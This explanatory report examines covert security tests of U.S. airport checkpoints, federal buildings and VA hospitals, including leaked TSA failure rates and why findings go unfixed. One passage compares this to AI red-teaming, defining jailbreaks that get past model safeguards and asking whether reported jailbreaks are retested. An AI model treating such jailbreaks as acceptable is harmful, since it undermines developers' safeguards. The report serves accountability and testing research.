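# Covert security tests whose findings go unfixed, and whether AI red-team results meet the same fate

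## What covert security tests are and what counts as fixing a failure

In a covert security test, investigators pose as ordinary people or attackers without telling the staff they are testing. Governments use these tests at airport checkpoints and in public buildings, where real attacks are too rare to show how well guards and machines would stop one. The tester tries to get a dummy bomb, a gun or a false identity document past security, and the result is whether anyone stops it.

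When testers get through, they report a finding, meaning a weakness that a test has shown, to the organisation responsible. Sometimes the weakness remains, and another team gets through years later by trying much the same thing. At a 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the committee chairman, Elijah Cummings, asked why auditors' warnings about airport security had "been languishing for years without being resolved". To understand why an organisation would leave a known weakness in place, it helps to know how a test works, who has to act on it, and what officials mean when they call a failure fixed.

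### How a test runs

Much of what the public knows about how covert security tests are run comes from *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. GAO staff watched 26 covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American air passengers.

A test starts with a scenario, a written plan that names the threat item and how the tester will carry it, such as an explosive device hidden in a shoe. The choice of scenario matters because a weakness that nobody tests for never becomes a finding. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through the faster lanes for passengers it considers low-risk. GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios one TSA office used the following year involved those lanes.

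Shortly before the test, managers notify the airport's security director and the local police. The tester then joins the queue as a passenger, with the item on their body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. Some testers carry false papers, with or without a weapon. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, described two testers travelling as a couple with altered boarding passes. The woman showed an ID with a photo that plainly wasn't of her. TSA's more careful teams give each tester a cover story for the trip, test several checkpoints at the same time and leave after one round, because word spreads among screeners as soon as one learns of a test.

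Screeners pass a test if they recognise the item and keep it out of the secure part of the airport. The miss rate is the share of tests they fail, and estimating it takes many repetitions. TSA, for example, ran one scenario, with assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags, 280 times at larger airports. After a test, the testers go over the result with the screeners and their supervisors. By law, a screener who fails may not return to that task before completing extra training.

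Some TSA testers also record why the screener failed, choosing among lack of knowledge, lack of skill and what TSA calls a "value" deficiency, meaning the screener did not consider the step important enough. This is the least reliable part of the record, because the testers GAO observed said they chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the others. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong fix, since a refresher course does little for a screener who knows the procedure but skips it.

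### Who does the testing

TSA tests its own security through two offices. The Inspection office sends teams from headquarters. Security Operations had airports test their own screeners and sent outside teams to repeat some of the same scenarios as a check. At checkpoints, the airports' tests produced higher detection rates than the outside teams' tests in each of the three half-year periods that GAO examined, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable data. Practices at two airports help explain the gap. At one, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At the other, a screener said staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

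The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) is further removed from TSA. It belongs to the same department but audits independently, and it reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his testimony as inspector general, Roth (2016) counted eight covert-test audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. GAO, which works for Congress and is outside the executive branch, has sent its own undercover investigators into federal buildings.

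A test result is easier to believe when the testers are further removed from the staff they test, but the agency may already know about the failures. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the inspector general's dismal 2015 airport results did not surprise TSA because its internal tests had shown similar failures. Auditors can only recommend repairs, and the agency decides whether to make them. Even TSA's in-house Inspection office is not responsible for the repairs that follow its tests, and Roth told senators that the office could not always ensure that other parts of TSA acted on its recommendations.

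### Where a finding can stall

Suppose testers have carried a simulated bomb through a checkpoint in a laptop bag often enough to rule out bad luck, and they write a report. Its details will probably be secret, because publishing what gets past screeners would help attackers. But secrecy also limits how many people can read the report, press for a repair or notice that none has been made.

If the testers work for the inspector general, the agency must then issue a management decision, a formal statement of whether it accepts the recommendations and what it will do about them. The White House budget office, which writes the follow-up rules for federal agencies, set the general limit at 180 days from the final report in *Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up* (Young, 2024). DHS gives itself only 90 days, and it missed that deadline in early 2026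 on a classified airport audit, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

A recommendation stays "open and unresolved" until the department submits a plan that its inspector general accepts, which can take years. DHS OIG's *DHS Open Unresolved Recommendations More Than Six Months Old* (2020) lists one recommendation from the 2017 covert tests of airport checkpoints as 918 days old. The recommendation's text is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute concerned a serious issue or a minor one.

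A recommendation can count as "resolved" while the weakness that the test found remains. Under the rules that Young issued, a recommendation normally becomes resolved when the auditors and the agency agree on what to do. If they disagree, it becomes resolved when the agency makes its decision, even if it decides to do nothing. A GAO recommendation counts as resolved once the agency has replied to Congress and GAO.

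Someone then has to be responsible for fixing the problem. TSA set up a central process for its in-house findings in 2015, after concluding that its earlier arrangements did not make anyone sufficiently accountable. The Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, three of them in checkpoint or baggage screening. By September 2018 TSA had closed one of them, two years after it was submitted, when the office concerned changed its policy. The other eight had been in the process for between four months and two and a half years. GAO found that three of those eight had waited four, five and seven months before TSA named an office to lead the work.

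A repair is a change that removes a weakness or makes it much harder to exploit, and naming an owner for the weakness does not produce one. Of the five weaknesses that had owners when GAO did its review, three had repair work in progress. TSA officials blamed slow repairs on turnover among leaders and staff and on the number of offices that a technical solution can involve. Those reasons are believable, but they are weaker reasons for having no timetable, and TSA agreed that its process lacked clear deadlines. In the meantime, its Inspection office helped with stopgaps, such as interim guidance to airports after explosives specialists had used screening equipment incorrectly to clear passengers.

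The next step is closure, which means administratively marking the weakness as finished. At TSA, a committee closes a weakness after judging whether the remaining risk is within what the agency is willing to accept. This is defensible, since no checkpoint will stop everything, but it means the committee can close a weakness while part of it remains.

The direct way to learn whether a repair worked is to retest the same control later. GAO reported that the Inspection office conducts follow-up covert tests "in some cases" after closure. Inspection officials also said they would generally not use their limited resources to test a weakness that everyone already knows about. This makes sense for a team whose job is to find new weaknesses, but it makes a well-documented failure less likely to be retested, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether old weaknesses remain.

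The *Aviation Risk Mitigation and Security Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2025, would set deadlines for TSA's response to a weakness. TSA would have 90 days to analyse the cause, 150 more to decide whether to repair it, and 180 days after completing the repair to run a covert retest, where one applied. If TSA used every day available, the retest would come 420 days after the discovery, plus the time the repair took.

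### Three outcomes that look alike

An official who says a failure "has been addressed" could mean that the auditors closed a recommendation, the agency changed a procedure, or testers now get through less often. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

GAO now lists all nine recommendations from its 2019 audit as closed and implemented. One had asked for deadlines in TSA's repair process, and it closed when TSA produced a revised charter requiring, among other things, an owner for each weakness within 60 days. Closing it was proper, since TSA wrote the deadlines GAO had asked for. But the closure rests on a document, which doesn't show that TSA then met the deadlines or that screeners found more bombs. Overall implementation rates also count actions, not results. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) put DHS's rate at 86 percent for recommendations made five years earlier,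 against 77 percent across the government.

Auditors can check an agency's paperwork and close a recommendation even though the problem has not been fixed. The best example comes from outside airport security. DHS OIG's *Ineffective Implementation of Corrective Actions Diminishes DHS' Oversight of Its Pandemic Planning* (2020) reviewed 11 of the office's own earlier recommendations. DHS had supplied adequate paperwork for all 11, but in three cases the corrective action had not worked. One recommendation had asked DHS to put an office in charge of protective equipment. DHS named an office and wrote a plan, and the auditors closed the recommendation in 2015. Officials of that office later admitted that it had no dedicated staff or budget for the job. When the pandemic came, journalists reported that one DHS agency was holding 1.5 million expired masks, which were missing from an inventory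 that DHS had submitted to support closure. Another corrective action lapsed after DHS dissolved one of the two offices leading it and nobody took over the work. The auditors chose the 11 cases by judgment, so three in 11 is not an estimate of how often closed recommendations go unfixed.

A corrective action may also remain open after much of the work is done. Nine months after the final report on the 2015 airport tests, 21 of TSA's 22 planned corrective actions were still open, yet Roth told the Senate that he was satisfied with the response and described significant changes to leadership, training and operations.

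A changed procedure is closer to what a passenger would call a fix. In 2016 TSA analysed its covert-test failures and found that X-ray operators struggled with certain kinds of objects in crowded bags. At several airports, it tried out new rules, such as requiring travellers to take electronics larger than a phone out of their carry-on bags. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA then applied the rules nationwide. Without the trial, the rule change would have been evidence only that screeners had new instructions, not that they detected more.

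A lower miss rate on retest is the strongest evidence that a failure has been fixed, and the hardest to get. The later test has to be about as difficult as the earlier one, and the screeners must not know about it in advance. TSA's older data did not meet that standard, and after GAO's audit the agency concluded that the results were not reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it started a new programme, Index Testing, which uses standardised items and specially trained teams to track detection rates for certain threats over time. This is the right kind of test for the question, but DHS treats detection rates as classified. The public can look up closures and see some changed procedures at checkpoints, but rarely learns the miss rate.

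### The same question about AI models

AI developers face a version of this problem. A red team is a group assigned to attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. CBS News used the term for the inspector general's airport testers. In AI red-teaming, the testers try to make a model behave dangerously, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a weapon or to help with a computer break-in. The model's safeguards are the training, filters and monitors meant to prevent such help, and an input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. The testers report what worked, and the developer decides how to respond, which may mean retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting who can use the system, or accepting the risk and changing nothing.

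A reported jailbreak can go unfixed in the same ways as the laptop bag failure. The developer may not respond, may not assign anyone to fix the problem, or may announce a new safeguard that nobody retests. Retesting is easier with AI, because a developer can run an old attack against a new model, while retesting a checkpoint means sending someone to the airport. The important comparison is whether, after a report, later testers using the same attack or a close variant succeed less often, and whether that happens more reliably with AI models than at checkpoints and guarded doors.

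## Undercover tests at airport checkpoints

Government testers have carried fake weapons through American airport checkpoints since the 1970s, but the public has seen failure rates from only a handful of rounds. Auditors published the early figures, and the later ones leaked. The known rates range from 13 percent in 1978 to about 95 percent in 2015, and the 2017 rate was lower than the 2015 one. The tests differed too much for these figures to show that security got worse between 1978 and 2015 or improved by 2017.

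### Tests before 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, made airlines screen all passengers from January 1973, after a wave of hijackings. Most airlines hired security companies to do the screening. FAA agents tested the screeners by posing as passengers with weapons in their bags or on their bodies. Some agents carried standard objects such as guns, which were fairly easy to spot, and the FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 if its screeners missed one. Others carried simulated bombs, which were harder to find, but the FAA regarded these as a training tool and issued no fines for missing them.

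In 1978, screeners missed 13 percent of the test objects in carry-on bags, according to GAO's *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (2000). The FAA and the airlines considered that rate "significant and alarming".

The best-documented round came eight years later. GAO's *FAA Preboard Passenger Screening Test Results* (1987) covers 2,419 tests that FAA ran between September and December 1986, mostly at major airports. Screeners missed the test object in 496 of them, or 20 percent. Detection rates at 28 major airports ranged from 34 to 99 percent. GAO did not validate the data. It also did not compare them with earlier rounds, because each round had used a different approach and sample size. A ten-month nationwide test also produced an 80 percent detection rate, according to GAO's *FAA's Implementation of a Performance Standard for Passenger Screening Process* (1987).

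These tests were easy for the screeners. An inspector could put only two or three ordinary things in the bag with the weapon, such as a sweater, a book and a shirt, and could not hide the weapon among them. At some airports the screeners knew the inspectors by sight. A real attacker would probably have got through more than 20 percent of the time.

FAA began restricting its test results in 1997, but GAO's 2000 report describes joint tests that FAA and another country had run with the same procedures and objects. The other country's screeners found the objects at more than twice the American rate. GAO withheld the detection rates and the country's name, but since a rate can't exceed 100 percent, the American screeners must have missed more than half of the objects.

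GAO also found that FAA had recorded progress that had not happened. FAA had a target for detecting dangerous objects in carry-on bags, and it measured its performance by pooling the results for standard objects and simulated bombs. In 1999 it ran more tests with standard objects, which were easier to detect, and fewer with simulated bombs, so the combined detection rate rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screeners catch 90 percent of guns and 40 percent of bombs. If half the tests use guns, the detection rate is 65 percent. If four in five use guns, the rate is 80 percent, even though the screeners have not improved. GAO recommended separate goals for the two kinds of object. FAA disagreed, saying that its parent department was trying to limit the number of goals.

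### The first leaks

TSA took over screening after the attacks of September 2001 and kept test results secret, so the next figures reached the public through leaks. Little evidence is available for the 2000s. John Mica, a Florida congressman who helped write the law that created TSA, recalled a 2007 USA Today story reporting that screeners had failed to find dangerous items 75 percent of the time. He was speaking at a November 2015 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *TSA* (2017). Mica named no airports and gave no number of tests, so his figure is weak evidence of how well screening worked across the country.

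The inspector general's office also ran tests in these years. Its audits of body scanners in 2011 and of access to secure airport areas in 2012 both found significant vulnerabilities, but the published summaries gave no failure rates.

### The 2015 tests

On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Most people still cite this figure, which came from officials briefed on the results. In one test, screeners patted down a tester after he set off a metal detector but missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

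The figure almost certainly comes from DHS OIG's audit OIG-15-150, issued that September. ABC attributed it to a recent inspector general's report, and the department's reply to ABC referred to that report's "initial findings". Eight days after the story, Roth (2015) told senators in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* that his office had recently finished the fieldwork for a covert test of checkpoint screeners and body-scanner software, and that he expected to issue the final report in late summer or early autumn.

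The report dated 22 September matches that description. Its public version, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), is a one-page summary. It withholds the number of tests, the airports and the results, and mentions a single recommendation without describing it. In November Peter Neffenger, who had taken over TSA that summer, confirmed to the House committee that the findings had leaked, but he did not confirm the figure of 67 of 70. That figure is best treated as a leaked preliminary count, which the classified final report may or may not repeat.

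The ABC story warrants some caution because it described "Red Teams" at dozens of the busiest airports, while Roth testified that his own auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes. ABC's sources may have confused the audit with TSA's in-house tests. Still, nobody who had seen the classified results suggested that the leak made them look worse than they were. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts congressman who attended a classified briefing, told the hearing that "pathetic" was a better word than Roth's "disappointing".

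Roth's written testimony for that hearing, *TSA* (2015), gave the fullest public account of the tests. The auditors tried several ways of hiding prohibited items and otherwise behaved like ordinary passengers. Most went through body scanners, or through a metal detector if TSA happened to send them to a faster lane. The results were consistent across all the airports tested, whether the screeners were private or TSA staff. Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and wrote that his team had found "layers of security simply missing". He could not say in public how much each cause contributed.

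Neffenger disagreed about the technology. He told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the body scanners performed to the expected standard when staff used them properly. He blamed pressure to clear passengers quickly, poor understanding of the equipment and inadequate procedures for resolving alarms. Jennifer Grover of GAO offered a way to reconcile the two accounts. She said TSA had evaluated the scanners in a laboratory but had not evaluated how screeners used them at airports. Even when a scanner marks the right spot, a screener can miss the item during a careless pat-down.

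### What TSA changed

Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, called in TSA's leaders and ordered a plan within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results. He later required progress reports every two weeks. During August and September, TSA put every frontline screener through an eight-hour course on the failures and on what the machines could and could not do. Neffenger said that TSA had never explained this to most of them.

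Neffenger also cut down the procedures. TSA had expected screeners to memorise 3,100 tasks and 88 forms of pat-down, which he called impossible. It replaced these procedures with an illustrated guide of about 25 pages. Most of the 38 measures TSA used to judge airport managers had concerned waiting times, and Neffenger stopped using waiting time as a primary measure. By 12 September he had also stopped randomly sending unvetted passengers to lanes with lighter screening, a practice that at its peak had covered about 14 percent of daily travellers.

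These changes matched the causes Neffenger had identified and went further than telling the screeners who failed the tests to improve. He thought stopping there was the usual mistake. He said an agency that has to run checkpoints every day tends to correct the team that failed and move on, and then the same failure turns up somewhere else.

But there was little evidence that the changes worked. Neffenger mentioned "anecdotal" early results showing much better performance where TSA had recently retested. Grover replied that training was necessary but not sufficient, and that TSA needed to measure its effect. Roth planned to look again 90 days after his report and said his office would be sceptical until then.

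### The 2017 tests and what followed

DHS OIG reported on its next major round of checkpoint tests in *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (September 2017). The one-paragraph public summary reports weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures, the same three areas as in 2015. It mentions eight recommendations but does not list them.

News outlets reported failure rates in November, after a classified briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quoted an unnamed source who put the rate at more than half. When ABC asked whether it was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." The widely repeated figure of 80 percent therefore began as a reporter's suggestion. CBS News' *TSA screenings fail to spot weapons most of the time, agency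 says* gave the rate as more than 70 percent. Neither outlet gave the number of tests.

The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, called the briefing "disturbing". He reminded members that its contents must stay classified, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. TSA accepted the findings. Its new head, David Pekoske, wanted CT scanners, which produce a 3D image of a bag, but he told Congress that TSA could not afford them on its existing budget.

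ABC's source described the 2017 result as an improvement on 2015. If both leaked figures are right, screeners stopped about 4 in 100 testers in 2015 and about 20 in 100 in 2017. That is nearly a fivefold increase, though most testers still got through.

Later official reports have left out the numbers. At TSA's request, GAO removed all covert-test results from the public version of its 2019 audit. When the inspector general later tested checked-baggage screening, HSToday, a trade publication, could report only that the auditors had found vulnerabilities and made three undisclosed recommendations. The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2025, and its report is also classified.

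| Round | Testers | Tests | Share missed | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FAA | Not given | 13% | Official |
| September to December 1986 | FAA | 2,419 | 20% | Official |
| Reported in 2007 | Not given | Not given | 75% | Leaked, known here through Mica |
| Reported in 2015 | DHS OIG | 70 | 95.7% | Leaked |
| Reported in 2017 | DHS OIG | Not public | More than 70%, perhaps 80% | Leaked |

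### How far to trust 67 out of 70

Seventy tests is a small sample, so some of the result could be luck. For 67 misses in 70 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 88 to 99 percent. Even at the low end, screeners would miss most such attempts, so bad luck alone can't explain the result.

The calculation assumes, however, that the tests were independent, meaning that the outcome of one had no connection with the outcome of another. Seventy tests at eight airports comes to about nine per airport, and tests at the same airport share machines, supervisors and local habits. Statisticians allow for this by working out an effective sample size:

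effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number per airport, and ρ measures how alike the results at one airport are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). If ρ were, for illustration, 0.2, the 70 tests would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 81 to 99 percent, and even the low end would be a terrible result.

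Differences between airports may not have mattered much in this case. If the leaked count and Roth's eight airports refer to the same tests, the three testers who were stopped were at no more than three airports, so at least five airports stopped nobody. This fits Roth's statement that the results were consistent.

A bigger worry is that the auditors may have reused hiding places. If they had one very good way of concealing a fake bomb and used it in half of the 70 tests, the results would largely measure that one weakness. Roth said that his team used different methods, but the public doesn't know how many, or how often the team used each.

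The calculation also assumes that the tests were representative of a larger set of cases. Auditors cannot sample future attacks at random, as a pollster samples voters from a list. They have to choose the items, hiding places and airports, and they have good reason to choose ones that might expose a problem. The 1986 results show how much the choice of airport alone can matter. The leaked figure is therefore good evidence that screeners missed almost everything the auditors tried, but much weaker evidence of their miss rate for all the weapons people might try to carry.

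### What the failure rate measures

TSA officials have argued that covert testers have an unfair advantage. In 2013 a tester at Newark airport got through a metal detector and a pat-down with a fake bomb hidden on his body. At a House hearing that year, John Pistole, then head of TSA, called the agency's red-team testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what its screening rules were, as Fishel and colleagues recount. TSA also said the testers often made their tests as difficult as possible. If so, their success rate would overstate how often most attackers could get through.

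The argument is much weaker against the 2015 tests. Roth's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, and a terrorist who had prepared for months should do at least as well. Their office had been running covert tests of airport screening since 2004, though, and somebody there had to decide what they would carry and where they would hide it. They also had less reason to look nervous, because they weren't risking prison or death. But these advantages don't excuse screeners for missing the objects.

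Officials also disagreed about how much of the security system the auditors had tested. The department told ABC that airports had other layers of security, such as bomb-sniffing dogs. Neffenger said that the tests had focused on one element, the body scanners, and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth said that his auditors had tested the whole checkpoint, including the machines, the staff and the procedures, and that it would be misleading to imply that the results did not reflect "the effectiveness of the totality of aviation security".

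Roth was right about the checkpoint. His office's summary says the tests covered how well screeners resolved alarms, as well as the scanners and their software. But "the totality of aviation security" was too broad, because checkpoint tests don't show whether intelligence agencies would have caught a plotter earlier. Roth himself cited plots they had stopped, including the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives.

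He had a better answer to the claim that other layers would make up for a weak checkpoint. He wrote that intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001, so they can't be relied on to stop an unknown attacker from reaching the airport. And when TSA sent unvetted passengers to lanes with lighter screening, the extra precautions meant to compensate were often missing. An additional layer reduces the risk only if someone operates it and it can catch people the checkpoint misses.

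People also sometimes read a 95 percent miss rate as the chance that an attack will succeed. That chance depends on several things:

chance of a successful attack = chance that someone tries × chance that they reach the checkpoint × miss rate × chance that the attack then works

Each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. TSA was screening about 660 million passengers a year, and Neffenger agreed that only a very small percentage of them posed any risk. The chance that any particular flight will be attacked can therefore be tiny even when the miss rate is very high.

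The miss rate still matters. All else equal, reducing it from 95 to 80 percent would cut the chance of a successful attack by about a sixth. A lower miss rate may also discourage some attempts. Neffenger hoped that checkpoints deterred most would-be attackers, and a checkpoint known to miss nearly everything is a poor deterrent.

### One route or a trend

One successful test is enough to reveal a way past screening. When screeners missed the fake bomb taped to the tester's back, TSA learned that a pat-down could miss an object there even after an alarm. It could teach screeners to check the back without first knowing the national miss rate.

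Failure rates can show a trend only if the tests are comparable, which Mica overlooked at the 2015 hearing. He noted that the leaked failure rate had risen from 75 to 95 percent while the workforce grew from 30,000 screeners to 46,000, and concluded that screening had got worse. ABC's source drew the opposite conclusion in 2017. Either could be right, but harder or easier tests would produce the same numbers, just as easier tests had made the FAA appear to improve in 1999.

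A reliable comparison also takes many tests. If the true miss rate fell from 95 to 80 percent, testers would need about 75 independent tests in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. For a fall from 95 to 90 percent, they would need well over 400. TSA's 280 runs of a single scenario show that large samples are feasible, but the results are secret.

The most useful public evidence about a trend comes from checked baggage, which the inspector general's office tested for reports in 2009 and 2014. The figures are secret, but the office had access to both sets and concluded that TSA had not improved its screening of checked bags in those five years, despite spending about $550 million on equipment and training.

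## Undercover tests at federal buildings, hospitals and licensing offices

GAO publishes many of its undercover results from federal buildings, veterans' hospitals and the agencies that license radioactive material, so outsiders can compare them over time more easily than airport results. In the clearest repeated failure, sellers of radioactive material accepted an altered or forged licence from GAO's investigators in 2007, in 2016 and again in a test that GAO reported in 2022. Guards at federal buildings missed a smaller share of test items in 2024 than in 2009, but the items were so different that the drop may not reflect any improvement by the guards.

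### Bomb parts at federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the private guards who screen visitors at about 2,500 federal buildings. In April and May 2009, GAO investigators tried to carry bomb parts into ten of these buildings in four cities and succeeded every time, as GAO (2009) told Congress that July. All ten buildings were at level IV on a five-level risk scale.

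The investigators had worked out the bomb's design, a liquid explosive with a small detonator, from public information. They diluted the material so that it could not explode. At the entrance they showed a driver's licence, walked through the metal detector and put their briefcases on the X-ray belt. At three buildings the guard wasn't looking at the screen as some of the parts went through. One guard asked about an item and then let it pass. Inside, the investigators assembled the bomb in a restroom, sometimes after asking an employee to unlock the door, and carried it around several floors in a briefcase.

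Two of the ten buildings had no guards at the entrance, so only eight of the attempts tested guards. GAO had planned more tests but stopped because every attempt had worked. Stopping made sense for proving that the weakness existed, but it left a very small baseline for later comparisons.

One likely cause was a lack of training. In one region, FPS had not given about 1,500 guards the required X-ray and metal-detector training since 2004. After the tests, FPS raised the requirement from 8 hours to 16. It also sped up a March 2009 directive that called for two guard inspections a week at level IV buildings. Inspections rose by about 40 percent between July and October 2009, but FPS did not expect to finish the new training until the end of 2010.

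FPS also began testing its guards more. It had tried this before, with mixed success. In 2008, testers in one region lost track of a box containing a fake bomb, and a guard took it to the mail room, opened it and panicked. The region then cancelled its testing programme. From July 2009, FPS ran 53 tests in six regions with guns, knives and fake bombs, and guards missed the item in 35 of them. FPS had not yet given most of the new training, so these results don't show whether it worked.

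The tests show that X-ray training could fix only some of the failures. In one test, a metal detector and a hand wand both reacted to a knife on the tester's body, but the guard failed to find it. In another, guards spotted a fake gun in a bag. While they were all watching the man who had brought it, a second tester walked through the checkpoint with two knives.

### Knives and pepper spray in 2024

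GAO's investigators returned to federal buildings in early 2024 and ran 27 tests at 14 of them, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). In each test, they carried a bag that held a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The guards missed the item in 13 tests, or 48 percent.

With so few tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the guards' miss rate on such attempts runs from about 31 to 66 percent. GAO also deliberately picked buildings of varying size, location and risk level, so the result isn't an estimate for all 2,500 buildings.

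FPS recorded 529 tests of its own in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, a much larger sample than GAO's. GAO set aside 41 because the written accounts were unclear or didn't match the stated outcome, and found that guards had missed the item in about half of the other 488. This is similar to the result of GAO's own tests, which makes it less likely that GAO's result was due to chance.

| Round | Items | Tests | Missed | 95 percent interval for the miss rate |
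|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, April and May 2009 | Bomb parts | 8, at guarded entrances | 8 | 68–100% |
| FPS, from July 2009 | Guns, knives, fake bombs | 53 | 35 | 53–77% |
| FPS, fiscal years 2020–2023 | Not reliably recorded | 488 | About half | About 46–54% |
| GAO, early 2024 | Baton, pepper spray, knife tool | 27 | 13 | 31–66% |

Guards missed the items in 100 percent of GAO's first-round tests and 48 percent of its second-round tests. The difference is unlikely to be luck. If guards had been equally likely to miss the items in both rounds, a gap this large would occur only about once in 100 times.

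But in 2009 the investigators carried bomb parts, which they concealed by methods that remain classified, while in 2024 they carried ordinary weapons in a bag. Guards may find a baton easier to recognise than the parts of a homemade bomb. The buildings differed too, since three of the 14 in 2024 were lower-risk.

David Marroni, the GAO director responsible for the 2024 work, told Federal News Network that his team didn't repeat the bomb test because of how guards might react to finding a bomb. They were likelier to stay calm if they caught an investigator with pepper spray or a knife, which visitors might plausibly bring by mistake. That is a good reason to change the test, but the new test doesn't show whether guards got better at finding bomb parts. FPS's records for 2020 to 2023 show that guards still missed improvised explosive devices in some tests.

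FPS's two sets of tests make a somewhat better comparison, because the same agency ran both. Guards missed about two-thirds of the items in 2009 and about half in the later period. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Guards may have improved, though slowly, but FPS may also have used easier items or tested different kinds of buildings in the later years. GAO judged the records too unreliable to show which items the testers had carried. FPS has supplied all its regions with a standard test kit since 2022, which should make future rounds easier to compare.

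Guards also detected more than 750,000 prohibited items on visitors in those four years. A miss rate can't be calculated from that figure, because nobody counted the items that got through. Many visitors also carry a pocketknife or pepper spray without trying to hide it.

In GAO's *Federal Facility Security* (2024), FPS officials described plans to redesign the guards' initial course and give them more on-the-job training. GAO later criticized FPS for not using its test results to improve detection, and in May 2026 GAO still listed all four of its 2025 recommendations as open.

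### Veterans' hospitals and clinics

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs more than 1,300 medical facilities and has its own police force. In 2025, GAO investigators visited 30 of them unannounced, choosing hospitals and clinics in towns and rural areas across six of VA's 18 regions. According to GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), they tested whether staff would notice a weapon, stop someone drinking alcohol, and keep strangers out of areas closed to the public.

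For the weapon test, an investigator walked in with a multi-purpose tool in a backpack. Its knife blade was longer than 2.5 inches, the limit GAO applied under federal law. Staff at all 30 facilities failed to detect it, whereas guards at federal buildings caught about half the items. However, 28 of the 30 facilities had no metal detector, and neither VA policy nor the federal security standard required one. At those sites, the test showed that people could walk in with a concealed knife, but it revealed little about how alert the staff were.

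The other two facilities had metal detectors, but one detector was not in use. The other sounded an alarm, and nobody questioned or searched the investigator. Buying more detectors wouldn't fix this failure by staff.

GAO also used a stricter limit on knives than VA does. In *VA Medical Facility Security*, McNeil (2026), GAO's director for this work, told a House subcommittee that VA's regulation bans knives only when the blade is longer than 3 inches. GAO did not give the blade's exact length, so the tool may have complied with VA's rule.

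Staff needed no equipment to pass the alcohol test. An investigator sat in a waiting room for five minutes and drank from a bottle that was labelled as vodka but contained no alcohol. GAO ran this test at 26 facilities, and staff confronted the investigator at only one. In nine tests the investigators saw no security staff, so the problem there may have been staffing. The stronger evidence of poor vigilance comes from eight other tests, in which police or guards were nearby and either didn't notice or did nothing.

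Investigators also tried to enter private areas at 16 facilities and succeeded at eight, reaching areas including staff offices, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors stopped them at five. At two more, staff questioned them after they had got in. The investigators made these attempts when they saw an opportunity, so the results shouldn't be read as a failure rate for VA hospitals.

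VA already knew about such problems. Its own risk assessments from fiscal year 2023 to March 2025 identified 3,609 vulnerabilities at medical facilities, each with a recommended countermeasure. For more than 80 percent of those recommendations, VA had not documented whether it would act. Some managers had reasons for leaving entrances open. One worried that metal detectors would slow visitors down and need extra staff, and another that they would make the hospital feel less welcoming. A third hospital had recently started using a weapon-detection system, after staff raised safety concerns and someone died by suicide with a gun there.

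GAO wrote in its report that VA had provided no comments. In Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze*, VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said that VA had sent comments and GAO had left them out. A GAO spokesperson replied that VA's message, which agreed with the recommendations, had come after GAO sent the report to the senator who requested it. Slaven also said that VA had worked to reclassify its police officers so that they could earn more, and had put them under a single national office. Higher pay could help VA fill its police positions, almost a fifth of which were vacant in May 2025.

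GAO recommended that VA develop a plan to apply the federal security standard, assess the resources this would take, and communicate better with regional offices about a planning goal. None of the three recommendations was to search bags or install metal detectors. In June 2026, VA supplied the plan and GAO closed the first recommendation. Under the plan, VA aims to measure how well its security works by the end of June 2027. The 2025 results are only a baseline until someone retests the hospitals. Related recommendations from 2018 were still unfinished in June 2026, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates.

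### Licences for radioactive material

Companies use radioactive sources to check welds, measure soil and treat cancer. A terrorist could combine one with ordinary explosives to make a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences to buy these sources in some states, and state regulators handle most of the licensing in the others.

Regulators sort quantities of radioactive material into five categories. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times. Categories 4 and 5 cover smaller amounts, which are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

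An impostor has to get past both the regulator, which decides whether to issue a licence, and the seller, who decides whether the buyer's licence is genuine. GAO's tests are useful because they show how each control performed separately.

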